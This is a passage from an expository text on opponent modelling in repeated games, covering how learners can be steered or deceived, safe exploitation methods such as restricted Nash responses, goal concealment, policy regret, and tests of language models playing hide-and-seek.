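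The adversary had to suit the learner. An adversary trained to steer a standard learning algorithm achieved only 58% against the model of human behaviour, and the one trained for people achieved 55% against the algorithm.

In a second task, people had to press a key for most symbols but not for a rare one. The adversary controlled only when the rare symbol appeared and could not see anyone's responses. It raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 trials.

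In the third task, the two players had partly shared interests. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units and could invest some with a trustee. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the trustee decided how much to return. One adversary played the trustee and aimed to earn as much as possible. It returned a lot at first, then sharply less once people trusted it, and nothing in the last round. Another adversary aimed for equal earnings and reduced the gap between the players. If someone invested 10 units, for example, it returned about a third of the resulting 30, leaving both with about 20.

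The same method can therefore serve a selfish or a fair aim, as with the language models. People were at a disadvantage in the first two tasks because nothing suggested that anyone was responding to them or arranging the rewards. The gamblers in the slot-machine experiment described earlier had the same difficulty. The next section covers how a player can notice and resist such steering.

### When influence leads to cooperation

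In some of these experiments, mutual influence produced cooperation, and in others the better modeller exploited the weaker one. The most important difference is whether each player can influence the other. An M-FOS player exploits a naive learner but cooperates with another M-FOS player, and the models that Weis and colleagues trained extort a frozen opponent but cooperate with one that is still learning. When only one player plans around the other's learning, the second player has no way to penalize exploitation.

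Equal ability alone does not ensure cooperation, however. Lu and colleagues first trained their M-FOS players against naive learners and only gradually introduced them to each other, because the results of independent training can otherwise vary widely with the starting point. Without the fixed strategies, Weis and colleagues' models ended up defecting. In both cases, the players learned to profit from a responsive opponent before they learned to cooperate.

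How a player can influence a learner also depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can reward cooperation, but in chicken, the way to influence the other player is to commit to driving straight. Lu and colleagues set the penalty for a crash at 100, and two LOLA players lost an average of 86 each because each kept driving straight, expecting the other to swerve. LOLA beat M-FOS by 0.87 to −0.94 when M-FOS had to start from a random strategy, because LOLA committed after a single update. When M-FOS could choose its first strategy, it won by 0.5 to −1.5, so moving first mattered more than planning further ahead. In a zero-sum game such as matching pennies, players can't gain from cooperating, so better prediction can only help one side at the other's expense.

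Pure extortion is risky because a player usually meets more than one kind of opponent. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well in all kinds of tournament.

Cooperation between the players may also harm others. If the two firms in the duopoly learned to produce 3 units each, each would earn 18 instead of 16, but their customers would pay 6 a unit instead of 4.

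Most of this evidence comes from very small games, usually with two players, two moves and payoffs that never change. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, Lu and colleagues let M-FOS read its opponent's exact strategy. They tested it without that information in the Coin Game, but on a grid of only nine squares. There M-FOS scored 44 while a standard learner scored −25, and when two M-FOS players met, each scored about 21. The experiments with people were short and paid participants 40 cents plus small bonuses. Nearly all of the shapers practised extensively before the test on the same kind of learner or on a detailed model of one. A firm or a negotiator usually has one chance to influence a particular rival, and the rival may learn in a way that nobody has modelled.

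## Guarding against a player who misleads the model

In the investment game, the trustee program's generous early returns taught people to trust it, and they lost because of that trust. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007) point out in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* that a player can't learn from another without also being taught by them. The teacher may be dishonest, a problem the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm described in 2007 as getting taught and exploited. An opponent shows a false pattern, the observer commits to a strategy that beats it, and the opponent switches to whatever beats that strategy. This deception works only if the observer's model is wrong, whereas extortion can succeed even if the victim understands the strategy perfectly.

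### Bait in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose the winner of each round of rock-paper-scissors takes a point from the loser. In 20 rounds, the opponent has played rock ten times and paper and scissors five times each. If the opponent keeps to these proportions, always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 points a round. But if the opponent switches to scissors, always playing paper loses a point every round.

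If the observer plays paper during those 20 rounds, the deceiver loses 5 points on the bait. Five wins recover those points, and any further wins are a net gain. If the observer plays at random while gathering evidence, the deceiver loses nothing on average, because every move averages zero against random play.

An observer who keeps counting can still be misled. After three rounds of scissors, an observer who best responds to the full count will switch from paper to rock. A deceiver who keeps the same count knows this and switches to paper in time to beat rock.

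Like the earlier 20 rounds of cooperation, this record fits more than one kind of opponent. The player could be a deceiver or someone who likes rock. There might also be no pattern, since a player who chooses at random will play rock at least ten times in 20 rounds about 9% of the time.

An obvious compromise is to play paper for a share s of the rounds and choose at random in the rest. This earns 0.25s a round against the pattern and loses s a round to scissors. If d is the chance of facing a prepared counter-move, the average payoff is

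0.25s(1 − d) − sd = s(0.25 − 1.25d)

This is positive only if d is below 20%, whatever the value of s. Playing paper less often reduces the possible loss but doesn't change whether the bet is a good one.

### Restricted Nash response

The observer can do better by mixing paper with rock instead of with random play. Random play includes scissors, the worst move against someone who favours rock. Rock beats the scissors that a deceiver would use against paper.

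| Observer's strategy | Average against the pattern | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 |
| Paper a third of the time, otherwise random | 0.08 | −0.33 |
| Paper two-thirds, rock one-third | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

The mixture of paper and rock is a restricted Nash response, which Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) introduced in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*. The observer assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays as well as possible against the observer's strategy. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this as a game that begins with a chance move only the opponent can see. With probability p, the move leads to a copy of the game in which the model determines the opponent's moves. Otherwise, it leads to a copy in which the opponent is free to choose. The observer can't tell which copy they are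 in, so they solve for an equilibrium to find one strategy that suits both.

In rock-paper-scissors, the restricted response is to play at random if p is below 2/3, mix paper and rock as in the table if p is between 2/3 and 8/9, and play only paper if p is higher. The observer can therefore profit from the pattern when the chance of a prepared opponent is up to one in three, instead of one in five.

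Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with the same or a smaller worst-case loss earns more against the model. They also found that a little caution usually reduces earnings against the model only slightly. In the table, the mixture of paper and rock earns two-thirds as much as always playing paper, with a third of the risk.

They tested the method in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They modeled each of seven poker programs, typically from 5 million recorded hands. For each model, they calculated a best response and a restricted response, choosing p so that the restricted response could lose only about 100 units a hand. A unit is a thousandth of the smaller bet, and a player who always folds loses 750 units a hand. The table shows results for four of the programs.

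| Target program | Best response against target | Best response, worst result | Restricted response against target | Restricted response, worst result | Near-equilibrium program against target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −231 | 85 | −23 | 36 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −701 | 582 | −45 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −557 | 293 | −29 | 41 |
| S1399 | 118 | −109 | 112 | −24 | 68 |

The best responses did very well against their targets and badly against almost every other opponent. A prepared opponent can win more than 2,000 units a hand from the weak program A60, yet A60 beat every best response except the one designed for it. The best response to S1399 won 75 units a hand from S1239, about 30% less than S1239's own best response did, even though the two programs differ only in how long their designers' equilibrium calculation ran.

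The seven restricted responses earned an average of about 56 units a hand against all eight opponents, including the near-equilibrium program, while the best responses lost about 63. The near-equilibrium program also earned 56, so a restricted response helps only an observer who has some idea who the opponent is. In another test, a program chose among four counter-strategies during matches of 1,000 hands. It won more from two unfamiliar programs than the near-equilibrium program did when the four were restricted responses, but did poorly against both when they were best responses.

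None of these poker programs was trying to deceive anyone. The limit on losses also holds against a deceiver, but it applies to each hand separately, so a deceiver can win up to that amount repeatedly. The observer also must not raise p just because the record has grown longer. A thousand rounds of a false pattern give a more precise estimate of it than 20 do, but they don't show that the opponent will keep to it.

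### Risking only what the opponent has given away

*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) showed how to limit the loss over a whole match. An observer who plays an equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game is guaranteed a certain average payoff, called the value of the game. Some mistakes by the opponent give the observer more than this. The observer keeps a running total of the extra payoff and takes a risk only when the total covers the possible loss.

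In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, this rule never lets the observer exploit anyone, because even an opponent who plays rock too often loses nothing on average to a player who chooses at random. But suppose the opponent sometimes fails to move in time and forfeits a point. After one forfeit, the observer has an allowance of 1 and can risk playing paper in the next round. If the opponent plays rock, the allowance rises to 2. If the opponent plays scissors, it falls to zero and the observer goes back to random play. With an allowance of only one-third, the observer could still use the mixture of paper and rock from the table.

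A round that the observer wins only because of their own random choice doesn't add to the allowance, because the same strategy would have averaged zero against the opponent's move. An observer who risked such wins would lose their lucky gains to a prepared opponent without recovering their unlucky losses, so they would end up below zero on average.

With this rule, bait can't be profitable on average, because the deceiver has to give points away before the observer takes any risk and can win back at most what they gave.

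*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes how the idea developed. In 2004, McCracken and Bowling proposed a similar running allowance but could guarantee its safety only in a game that never ends. Ganzfried and Sandholm at first conjectured that nobody could exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game, then disproved this in the 2015 paper.

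Hidden information makes gifts harder to count. Even if a poker player shows their cards at the end of a hand, the observer doesn't learn what the player would have done with other cards. One version of the method therefore assumes that the opponent would have played as well as possible against the observer's strategy in every situation the observer didn't see. This can undercount gifts but won't overcount them.

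In large games, nobody can calculate an exact equilibrium, so the observer's starting strategy already has weaknesses. Jeary and Turrini measure gifts against the worst-case payoff of that starting strategy instead of the value of the game. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) uses a similar standard, under which trying to exploit an opponent should not make a player easier to exploit than before.

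### Checking a strategy before using it

The allowance can take a long time to build up. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) instead lets the observer set a fixed limit on the average loss per hand. Its program compares how often the opponent takes each action with the equilibrium frequency. It acts on a difference only when the evidence indicates that the gap exceeds 10 percentage points, with at most a 5% chance of any false alarm during the match. It then assumes the smallest gap that fits the evidence and calculates restricted responses for several values of p.

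Before using any of these strategies, the program calculates exactly how much the best possible opponent could win against it, and rejects the strategy if that amount exceeds the budget. This calculation doesn't use the opponent model, so a false pattern can lead the program to choose an unprofitable strategy, but not one that exceeds the budget.

Li and Huang tested this on 24 scripted opponents in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck. The program gained 6.2 times as much as an all-or-nothing rule, which waited for strong evidence before exploiting the opponent fully. Another program used the same estimates and the same values of p, but mixed the equilibrium strategy with a full best response, much like mixing random play with paper in rock-paper-scissors. A prepared opponent could have won 2.04 chips a hand from it, compared with a budget of 0.15.

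The calculation is feasible because Leduc is tiny. In a larger version of the game, short matches often ended before the program had enough evidence to act. The budget also applies to each hand separately, so a deceiver could win up to 120 chips on average over an 800-hand match without exceeding it. Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule allows no average loss.

Starting from an equilibrium strategy doesn't provide this protection unless the method also checks what happens after the player departs from it. *SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the equilibrium strategy for Leduc poker and let them adjust it to their estimate of the opponent's style. Against six common styles, this raised the average payoff per game from 0.78 to 1.14. But over 60 games against a language model guided only by the equilibrium strategy, SAGE lost an average of 2.97 per game. Sixty games are too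 few to measure this loss precisely, but nothing in the method limits it.

### A target class and a floor

These defences start from one model of one opponent, while Powers and colleagues start from a class of opponents, because no learner can do well against arbitrarily complicated players. The observer makes an informed guess about the class, plays nearly a best response to any member of it, and guarantees a minimum payoff if the guess is wrong. This minimum is the security value, the most a player can guarantee whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1 point a round, which a player can secure by always defecting.

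Powers and Shoham's algorithm should also do well against copies of itself. In the version for opponents with limited memory, the program first tries to teach its opponent to accept a deal that benefits both, and punishes refusals. It then explores to see whether the opponent fits the target class. If its average payoff later falls more than a small tolerance below the security value, it switches to the strategy that guarantees that value.

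Powers and Shoham compared it with other learning programs in games of 200,000 rounds, and it had the best average payoff in nearly every kind of game. It did less well in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, where the players can't both gain by cooperating.

A floor on the average can be slow to take effect. Suppose a partner cooperates for 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and then defects, while the observer relies only on the floor and keeps cooperating. The observer has 60 points after round 20 and earns nothing more, but their average doesn't fall to 1 until round 60. The partner can therefore exploit them for 40 rounds, until they have lost everything they gained above the floor. Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule has the same weakness, since an opponent can also win back earlier gifts under it. To keep their gains, an observer has to stop taking risks while still ahead.

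In games that aren't zero-sum, planning for the worst case may also be too pessimistic. A rival firm could flood the market and drive the price to zero, but it would give up its own profit. Damer and Gini propose a method for such games that balances doing well if the prediction is right, doing well against an opponent who best responds to the observer's strategy, and limiting the loss in the worst case. The observer sets the balance based on how confident they are in the prediction and how much risk they can accept.

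### When an honest opponent misleads the model

A model can also be wrong when nobody is trying to mislead it. A common approach in games with hidden information is to sample a few possible strategies before play, update the probability of each with Bayes' rule, and best respond to the average of the strategies, weighted by those probabilities. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) showed that this approach may never recover the opponent's strategy, even if that strategy never changes.

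Suppose an opponent plays rock 80% of the time, but the observer's candidate strategies each give rock a probability of at most 50%. Any average of those candidates will also give rock at most 50%, however much data the observer collects.

Including candidate strategies on all sides of the true one doesn't solve the problem. In another of Ganzfried's examples, the opponent chooses completely at random, and the observer considers three candidates.

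| Candidate | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| C | 20% | 30% | 50% |

The simple average of the three candidates gives each move a probability of one-third, which is exactly right. But Bayes' rule assumes that the opponent is using one of the candidates, so the probability shifts toward the single candidate that fits best. If each move comes up equally often, every three rounds multiply the odds of A over C by (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4)/(0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5), or about 1.07. After 300 rounds, A is more than 600 times as likely as C, and also far more likely than B.

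The observer then expects too little rock and always plays scissors. This loses nothing while the opponent plays at random, so the observer can't detect the mistake from its results. But an opponent who notices can win every round by playing rock.

Adding candidates reduces the error, but large games have far too many strategies to include them all. Ganzfried's alternative searches all possible strategies for the most probable one. Its estimate approaches the opponent's true strategy if that strategy stays fixed, play keeps reaching all the relevant situations, and the observations can distinguish different strategies. A deceiver who changes strategy violates the first condition.

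### Hiding a goal can be cheap

In rock-paper-scissors, each player knows the other's goal and is uncertain only about their next move. But when an observer infers a player's goals from their behaviour, as in the earlier auction examples, that player has a reason to act as if they wanted something else.

In the first-price auction without a reserve price, a bidder who values the item at 0.8 does best to bid 0.4 and earns 0.32 on average. The seller doubles each bid to estimate the bidder's value. If the bidder bids 0.3 instead, their average payoff falls only to 0.30, but the seller's estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Suppose the seller then offers the bidder a similar item at a fixed price just below the estimated value. The bidder pays about 0.2 less than they would have after bidding 0.4, which is ten times the average loss from bidding low in the auction.

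The disguise reduces the bidder's payoff only slightly because payoffs are almost flat near the best choice, as they were for the firm's small probes. Changing the bid by half as much would cut the loss to a quarter but would move the seller's estimate half as far.

*Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) applies a similar trade-off to a radar. A hostile target varies the conditions the radar faces, records the radar's responses and tries to work out the limits on the radar's resources. If the radar always makes the best choice within its limits, its responses must satisfy a set of inequalities, so the target looks for limits that would satisfy them.

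The radar calculates the margin by which its true limits pass this test. It then behaves as if its limits were slightly different, making the smallest change that reduces the margin by a chosen fraction η. With η = 0 there is no disguise, and with η = 1 the true limits fail the test. A larger η hides more but moves the radar further from its best choices. This adversary takes the responses at face value, but one who expected a disguise might be able to correct for it.

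Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, tested concealment on people who knew that they might be misled. As an example of concealment, suppose a driver has three possible destinations. An observer who uses the exponential rule from inverse reinforcement learning considers a destination less likely the longer the detour would be. If the driver takes the best route to one destination, and that route would be a detour of 2 units for each of the others, the observer gives the true destination a probability of 79%. If the route is half a unit too long for all three, the observer gives each a probability of one in three.

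The researchers tested two ways for a player to hide its destination. In the first, the player chose moves that kept the observer as uncertain as possible while still making progress. In the second, it mixed honest moves with irrational ones. Both made it harder for a simple recognition program and for 69 people to identify the destination. Irrational moves hid it better but lost the player more reward. Under both methods, the destination became clearer as the journey went on, because a player who wants to arrive must eventually head there.

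### When hiding makes learning worthless

Concealment can cancel out everything the observer hoped to gain by learning. Suppose a defender has one patrol for two ports and loses 1 if an attack succeeds at either. The attacker can see how often the patrol visits each port, and values a successful attack at 1 for port A and 3 for port B. If the defender knows these values, its best plan is to guard B just under 75% of the time. The attacker then chooses B, succeeds about a quarter of the time, and earns about 0.75 on average.

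A defender who doesn't know the attacker's values can try different schedules and note when the attacker switches ports. An honest attacker switches from B to A when B is guarded more than 75% of the time. But if the attacker switches at 50%, the defender concludes that both ports are worth the same and guards them equally. The attacker then keeps attacking B, succeeds half the time and earns 1.5.

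A defender who knew nothing about the attacker would also have guarded the ports equally. Jiarui Gan and colleagues showed in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) that an attacker who fakes their payoffs normally leads the defender to this kind of strategy, which is the safest against any attacker and requires no learning. Gan and colleagues suggest that the defender decide in advance how to respond to each set of payoffs they might infer, allowing for the chance that the attacker is faking. In their simulations, this substantially improved the defender's results.

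Economists call a similar problem in planned economies and regulated industries the ratchet effect. A Soviet factory manager who beat this year's target could expect a higher one next year, so managers held back. Suppose a regulated firm sells one unit a year at a price of 10, which just covers its cost. It could spend 5 once to cut the cost to 8. If the regulator resets the price every year to match the observed cost, the firm saves only 2 before the price falls, so it loses 3 overall. The firm therefore leaves its cost at 10, and the regulator never learns that 8 was possible.

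If the regulator promises to leave the price alone for five years, the firm saves 10, for a net gain of 5. Customers wait longer for a lower price, but they do get one. Britain set price limits for its privatised utilities for several years at a time partly for this reason. The promise works less well towards the end of the period, because with two years left the firm would save only 4, so it waits until after the next review. An observer can therefore learn more by promising to delay acting on the information, provided the other player believes the promise.

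### Making concealment part of the game

An observer who can't make such a promise can instead assume that the other player will hide their goal when doing so helps them. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) takes this approach and applies it to computer security, in a game where the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. The attacker has one of several possible intents, such as stealing payment details or disrupting machinery. Only the attacker knows which, but both sides know how likely each intent was at the start.

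A simple example shows why such an attacker might hold back. The attacker wants to reach one of two servers, and the defender initially thinks each is equally likely to be the target. In every round, the attacker attacks one server while the defender guards one. The attacker earns a point by attacking the target when it is unguarded. The defender sees the attacks but not the points.

If the attacker attacks the right server in the first round, they earn half a point on average but reveal their goal. The defender guards that server from then on, and the attacker earns nothing more. Choosing servers at random earns the attacker only a quarter of a point per round on average, but it keeps the goal hidden. An attacker who does this for nine rounds and attacks the right server in the tenth earns 2.75 points on average.

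The defender does worse by taking the attacks at face value. Suppose the defender always guards whichever server has been attacked more often. The attacker can attack the wrong server to draw the guard there, then attack the right one, and repeat this to earn 5 points in ten rounds. The defender would have lost no more by guarding a random server every time. In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler showed that a defender who allows for concealment can hold the attacker to about a quarter of a point per round in a long game of this kind.

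Zhang and colleagues' method calculates how much the attacker should reveal. The value of each position is the immediate payoff plus the discounted value of what follows, including how the attack changes what the defender could infer. If an attacker who wants server A attacks it 60% of the time, and one who wants B attacks A 40% of the time, an attack on A raises the probability that the attacker wants A from 50% to 60%. The attacker chooses these percentages by weighing the immediate payoff against the value of the defender's uncertainty later.

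The defender can't apply Bayes' rule without knowing the attacker's strategy, so instead they keep a number for each possible intent, roughly a running account of what an attacker with that intent stands to gain. They then guard the servers so that the attacker can't gain too much, whatever their intent. This replaces an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs with a short list of numbers, which is possible because the attacker knows everything the defender knows.

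The calculation still takes a lot of computing. If two players share a goal, one program can plan for both, but here the program has to find an equilibrium at every position and for every possible belief. Even if probabilities are rounded to the nearest 10%, each state of the network has 11 possible beliefs about two intents, 1,001 about five and 92,378 about ten. Zhang and colleagues therefore use an approximate algorithm that solves a series of smaller problems. In their simulations of attacks on a network, the resulting strategies did better than those from methods that infer fixed goals from past equilibrium play and then act on those goals. The defender still has to list every possible intent in advance, and the method assumes that neither side would benefit from a deal.

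## Measuring whether the model of the other player works

A model of another player can be right about some things and wrong about others, so no single score is enough to show whether it works. It helps to test separately whether the model predicts the other player's next move, whether it predicts how they would respond if you changed your strategy, and whether acting on it improves your results.

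### Forecasts, responses and payoffs

The observer who kept defecting against a tit-for-tat partner learned to predict the partner's moves almost perfectly, but lost 2 points a round by misjudging how the partner would respond to cooperation.

A poor forecast can also lead to a good decision. Suppose a hider chooses the left side 60% of the time, and a seeker gains a point for looking on the correct side and loses one otherwise. A seeker who forecasts a 99% chance of left always looks left and gains 0.2 points a round on average. A seeker who forecasts 50% has no reason to prefer either side, and one who therefore chooses at random averages 0 points a round. Yet the 50% forecast is closer to the truth, with a squared error of (0.5 − 0.6)² = 0.01, compared with 0.15 for the 99% forecast.

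With a real opponent, the observer sees only the moves, not the probabilities behind them, so the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the move occurred, 0 if not). Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Someone who knew this hider's exact probabilities would still score 0.24, so it takes many rounds to tell an excellent forecaster from one who knows nothing.

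To test whether a model predicts responses, the observer has to change strategy. In the earlier coin-toss test, the observer defected in a quarter of the rounds. The partner cooperated after 90% of the observer's cooperations and 30% of the observer's defections, or 75% of the time overall. Suppose the observer plans to defect for 20 straight rounds. The model of a responsive player predicts that the partner will cooperate in about 30% of those rounds, or 6. The fixed-opponent model predicts 75%, or 15. Writing down both predictions first makes the block of defections a clear test.

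### External regret and policy regret

Payoffs mean little without something to compare them with. Regret is the shortfall from the best alternative, where the alternatives are usually strategies that make the same move x in every round. External regret takes the other player's actual moves as given. Policy regret, which Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) introduced in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, counts how the other player would have responded to the alternative. If a player's moves are aₜ, the other player's are bₜ, and u is the player's payoff, then

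external regret = max over x of Σ u(x, bₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ)

policy regret = max over x of Σ u(x, bₜ(x)) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ)

where bₜ(x) is the move the other player would have made in round t if the player had chosen x from the start.

Suppose a player defects for ten rounds against a tit-for-tat opponent who begins by cooperating. The player earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Always cooperating would have earned only 3 against the opponent's one cooperation and nine defections. Defecting was the best choice against those moves, so external regret is 0. But if the player had always cooperated, the opponent would have too, and the player would have earned 30, so policy regret is 16.

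| Player's moves over ten rounds | Points | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 14 | 0 | 16 |
| Alternate, starting with defection | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 20 | 0 |

External regret ranks these three strategies in exactly the wrong order. Arora and colleagues explain that it compares the player with an impossible situation, in which the player makes different moves but the opponent still reacts to the original ones. A learning program can therefore reduce its external regret by making the alternatives look worse instead of earning more. Constant defection does this by provoking nine defections, against which cooperation would have earned nothing.

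Policy regret is harder to measure because the record of play does not determine it. An opponent who had decided in advance to cooperate once and then defect nine times would have left the same record. Against that opponent, always cooperating would have earned 3, so policy regret would be 0 instead of 16. A researcher with a simulated opponent can restart it and play the alternative. With a real opponent, the observer has to rely on a model of the opponent's responses, or try the alternative later and hope the opponent hasn't changed.

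### When the two measures conflict

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) proved in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that low policy regret doesn't guarantee low external regret, even though policy regret takes more into account. In a version of their example, a player chooses A or B in each round. After two As in a row, choosing A again earns half a point and choosing B earns a whole point. Otherwise the player earns nothing.

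Over 300 rounds, a player who always chooses A earns about 150 points, the maximum possible. But two As precede every choice, so B would apparently have earned a point each time, and external regret is about 150. A player who repeats A, A, B has no external regret, because they choose B whenever it would earn a point. But they earn only about 100 points, so their policy regret is 50. No strategy keeps both kinds of regret low, because each B earns half a point more than an A but resets the count, and the next two rounds then earn nothing.

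These payoffs don't come from an opponent with interests of their own. The 2018 paper also shows that the conflict disappears when both players use learning algorithms that have low external regret and are stable. An algorithm is stable if changing the other player's last few moves hardly affects what it does next. A short deviation then provokes almost no response, so counting the response hardly changes the measure. Several standard algorithms are stable, including multiplicative weights, which gradually shifts probability towards moves that would have earned more.

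The players can still do badly. Two such algorithms learn to defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, yet both kinds of regret are low. Their policy regret is low because the theorem's version counts only responses to a fixed number of recent moves, and neither algorithm responds noticeably to so few. Tit-for-tat is not stable in this sense, since its next move depends entirely on the other player's last one.

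### Opponents who never forget

Arora and colleagues proved in 2012 that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. In their proof, there are two moves, and the opponent knows the learner's program but not how its random choices will turn out. One of the moves must have a probability of at least one half of being the program's first. If the program starts with that move, the opponent makes it lose a point in every later round, whatever it does. Otherwise, it loses nothing.

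Over 1,000 rounds, the learner loses about 500 points or more on average, while always making the other move would have lost none. Learning can't help, because the only choice that mattered came before the learner had any evidence. External regret is zero, since no later move would have earned more than any other. The grim strategy, which defects forever once the other player defects, is a less artificial example of this problem.

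If the opponent remembers only the last m rounds, the effects of a mistake wear off. Arora, Dekel and Tewari's remedy is to repeat each move for a block of more than m rounds and treat the block's average payoff as a single observation. The table shows how this changes what a learner observes when it plays against tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Learner's choice | Payoff after cooperating | Payoff after defecting |
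|---|---|---|
| Cooperate for one round | 3 | 0 |
| Defect for one round | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperate for ten rounds | 3 per round | 2.7 per round |
| Defect for ten rounds | 1.4 per round | 1 per round |

One round at a time, defection always looks better. In blocks of ten, cooperation always does, and blocks of four would be enough.

The remedy slows learning, because a learner gets only one observation per block. Standard algorithms have external regret that grows with the square root of the number of rounds T, and the blocks turn this into policy regret that grows with T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, a million rounds would give a policy regret of about 10,000, compared with an external regret of 1,000. Average regret per round still approaches zero in both cases.

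### Repeated policy regret

Comparing a player only with constant moves can set too low a standard. Suppose a partner in the prisoner's dilemma retaliates only after two defections in a row. A player who always cooperates earns 3 a round and has no policy regret by this measure, but alternating between defection and cooperation would earn 4 a round because the partner would never retaliate.

*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) defines repeated policy regret, which compares a player's results with those of an alternative strategy that can depend on the history of play and change over time. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 0.6 and mutual defection 0.2, while a lone defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Players who minimise external regret end up defecting and earn 0.2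 a round. Two tit-for-tat players each earn 0.6 a round, but over 100 rounds each has an external regret of 40, because always defecting against the same cooperative moves would have earned 1 a round.

Their repeated policy regret is only 0.4 for the whole game, because defecting in the last round gains 0.4 and no other deviation does better. A player who defects earlier gains the same 0.4, but then has to accept a payoff of 0 in the next round to restore cooperation, which loses 0.6.

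With such a wide choice of alternatives, low regret is impossible without further limits. Liu and colleagues prove that three are necessary:

- The alternative strategy can't change too quickly. An opponent in a coin-guessing game can always show the side that the learner is less likely to guess, so the learner is wrong at least half the time on average. An alternative that could change freely would have guessed correctly in every round.
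- The alternative strategy can't have perfect memory. Otherwise a single unchanging strategy could work out the round number from the length of the history and use a separate guess for each round.
- The opponent can't have perfect memory either, even of the last round alone. An opponent can react to the learner's first move and then keep repeating its own previous move, which carries the effect of that first move forward indefinitely.

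Their main results therefore assume that memory fades, so that older moves have exponentially less influence on a player's choices.

The paper offers three algorithms. One relies on a subroutine that can solve a difficult optimisation problem, so it is more theoretical than practical. Another considers changes of strategy in only one round at a time, which simplifies the problem. In simulated stag hunts, it encouraged pairs of players to settle on hunting the stag together. The third treats the last few rounds as the current state of the game, just as M-FOS treats the players' strategies, and requires that opponents change their strategies slowly.

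The guarantee for the one-round method covers only opponents who hardly respond to earlier moves. With two players, it requires that differences in history change the probability of any move by at most a factor of 8/7, so an opponent's chance of cooperating can vary by at most about 7 percentage points. With the payoffs used in earlier sections, however, steady cooperation is worthwhile only if the partner retaliates about two-thirds of the time. The guarantee for the third algorithm does cover a tit-for-tat player who sometimes moves at random, but halving the average regret can take about 16 times as many rounds.

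*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends policy regret to games in which players see only part of the situation, as in the tiger game. The opponent's behaviour in each episode depends on the learner's last m policies. The learner keeps every model that fits the data reasonably well and chooses the policy that would earn most if the most favourable of those models were true. After each policy change, it ignores the first m − 1 episodes, when the opponent is still adjusting. It drops the policy as soon as new data contradict the model behind it.

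For a given game, policy regret then grows with the square root of the number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. Arora proves that no algorithm can achieve slower growth, even against an opponent who never responds. So under the paper's assumptions, an opponent's responses don't change how regret grows with time. The paper assumes that the learner's set of models includes the true one and that the opponent responds smoothly to changes in policy. An attacker who switches ports as soon as the patrol at one of them passes 75% would violate the second assumption.

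### Testing language models

Most tests of whether language models can reason about other people's minds ask questions about a fixed story. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue that such tests measure only "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict others, and miss "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt well to them. They found that many open models could predict their partners but struggled to adapt, even to partners with extremely simple strategies. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a gap between knowing and doing.

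In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) measured payoffs, forecasts and beliefs separately. Language models played hide-and-seek against programs that included the k-ToM players described earlier. The researchers could read these programs' beliefs and move probabilities directly, so they could check a model's forecasts against the true values. Each match lasted 50 rounds, and a player gained or lost a point in each round.

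The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on past games labelled with the move to make. The table shows its average score over 20 live matches.

| Opponent | Training | Score as seeker | Score as hider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-ToM | Before | −13.5 | −14.4 |
| 2-ToM | After | +2.3 | −1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | After | +1.9 | −14.7 |

Training almost eliminated the losses to 2-ToM, but as a hider the model still lost heavily to GPT-5.4, an opponent it had not trained against. Another Qwen model, trained by reinforcement learning, scored more than 30 points a match against a simple program that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones, but the model lost to GPT-5.4 in both roles.

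Better play didn't require accurate forecasts. One version of Qwen learned to state the opponent's likely strategy and next move before choosing its own, and its scores against 2-ToM improved in both roles. On six recorded games, training reduced the squared error of its forecasts from 0.168 to 0.131. Six games is a small sample, but always forecasting 50% would have had a much lower error of 0.052.

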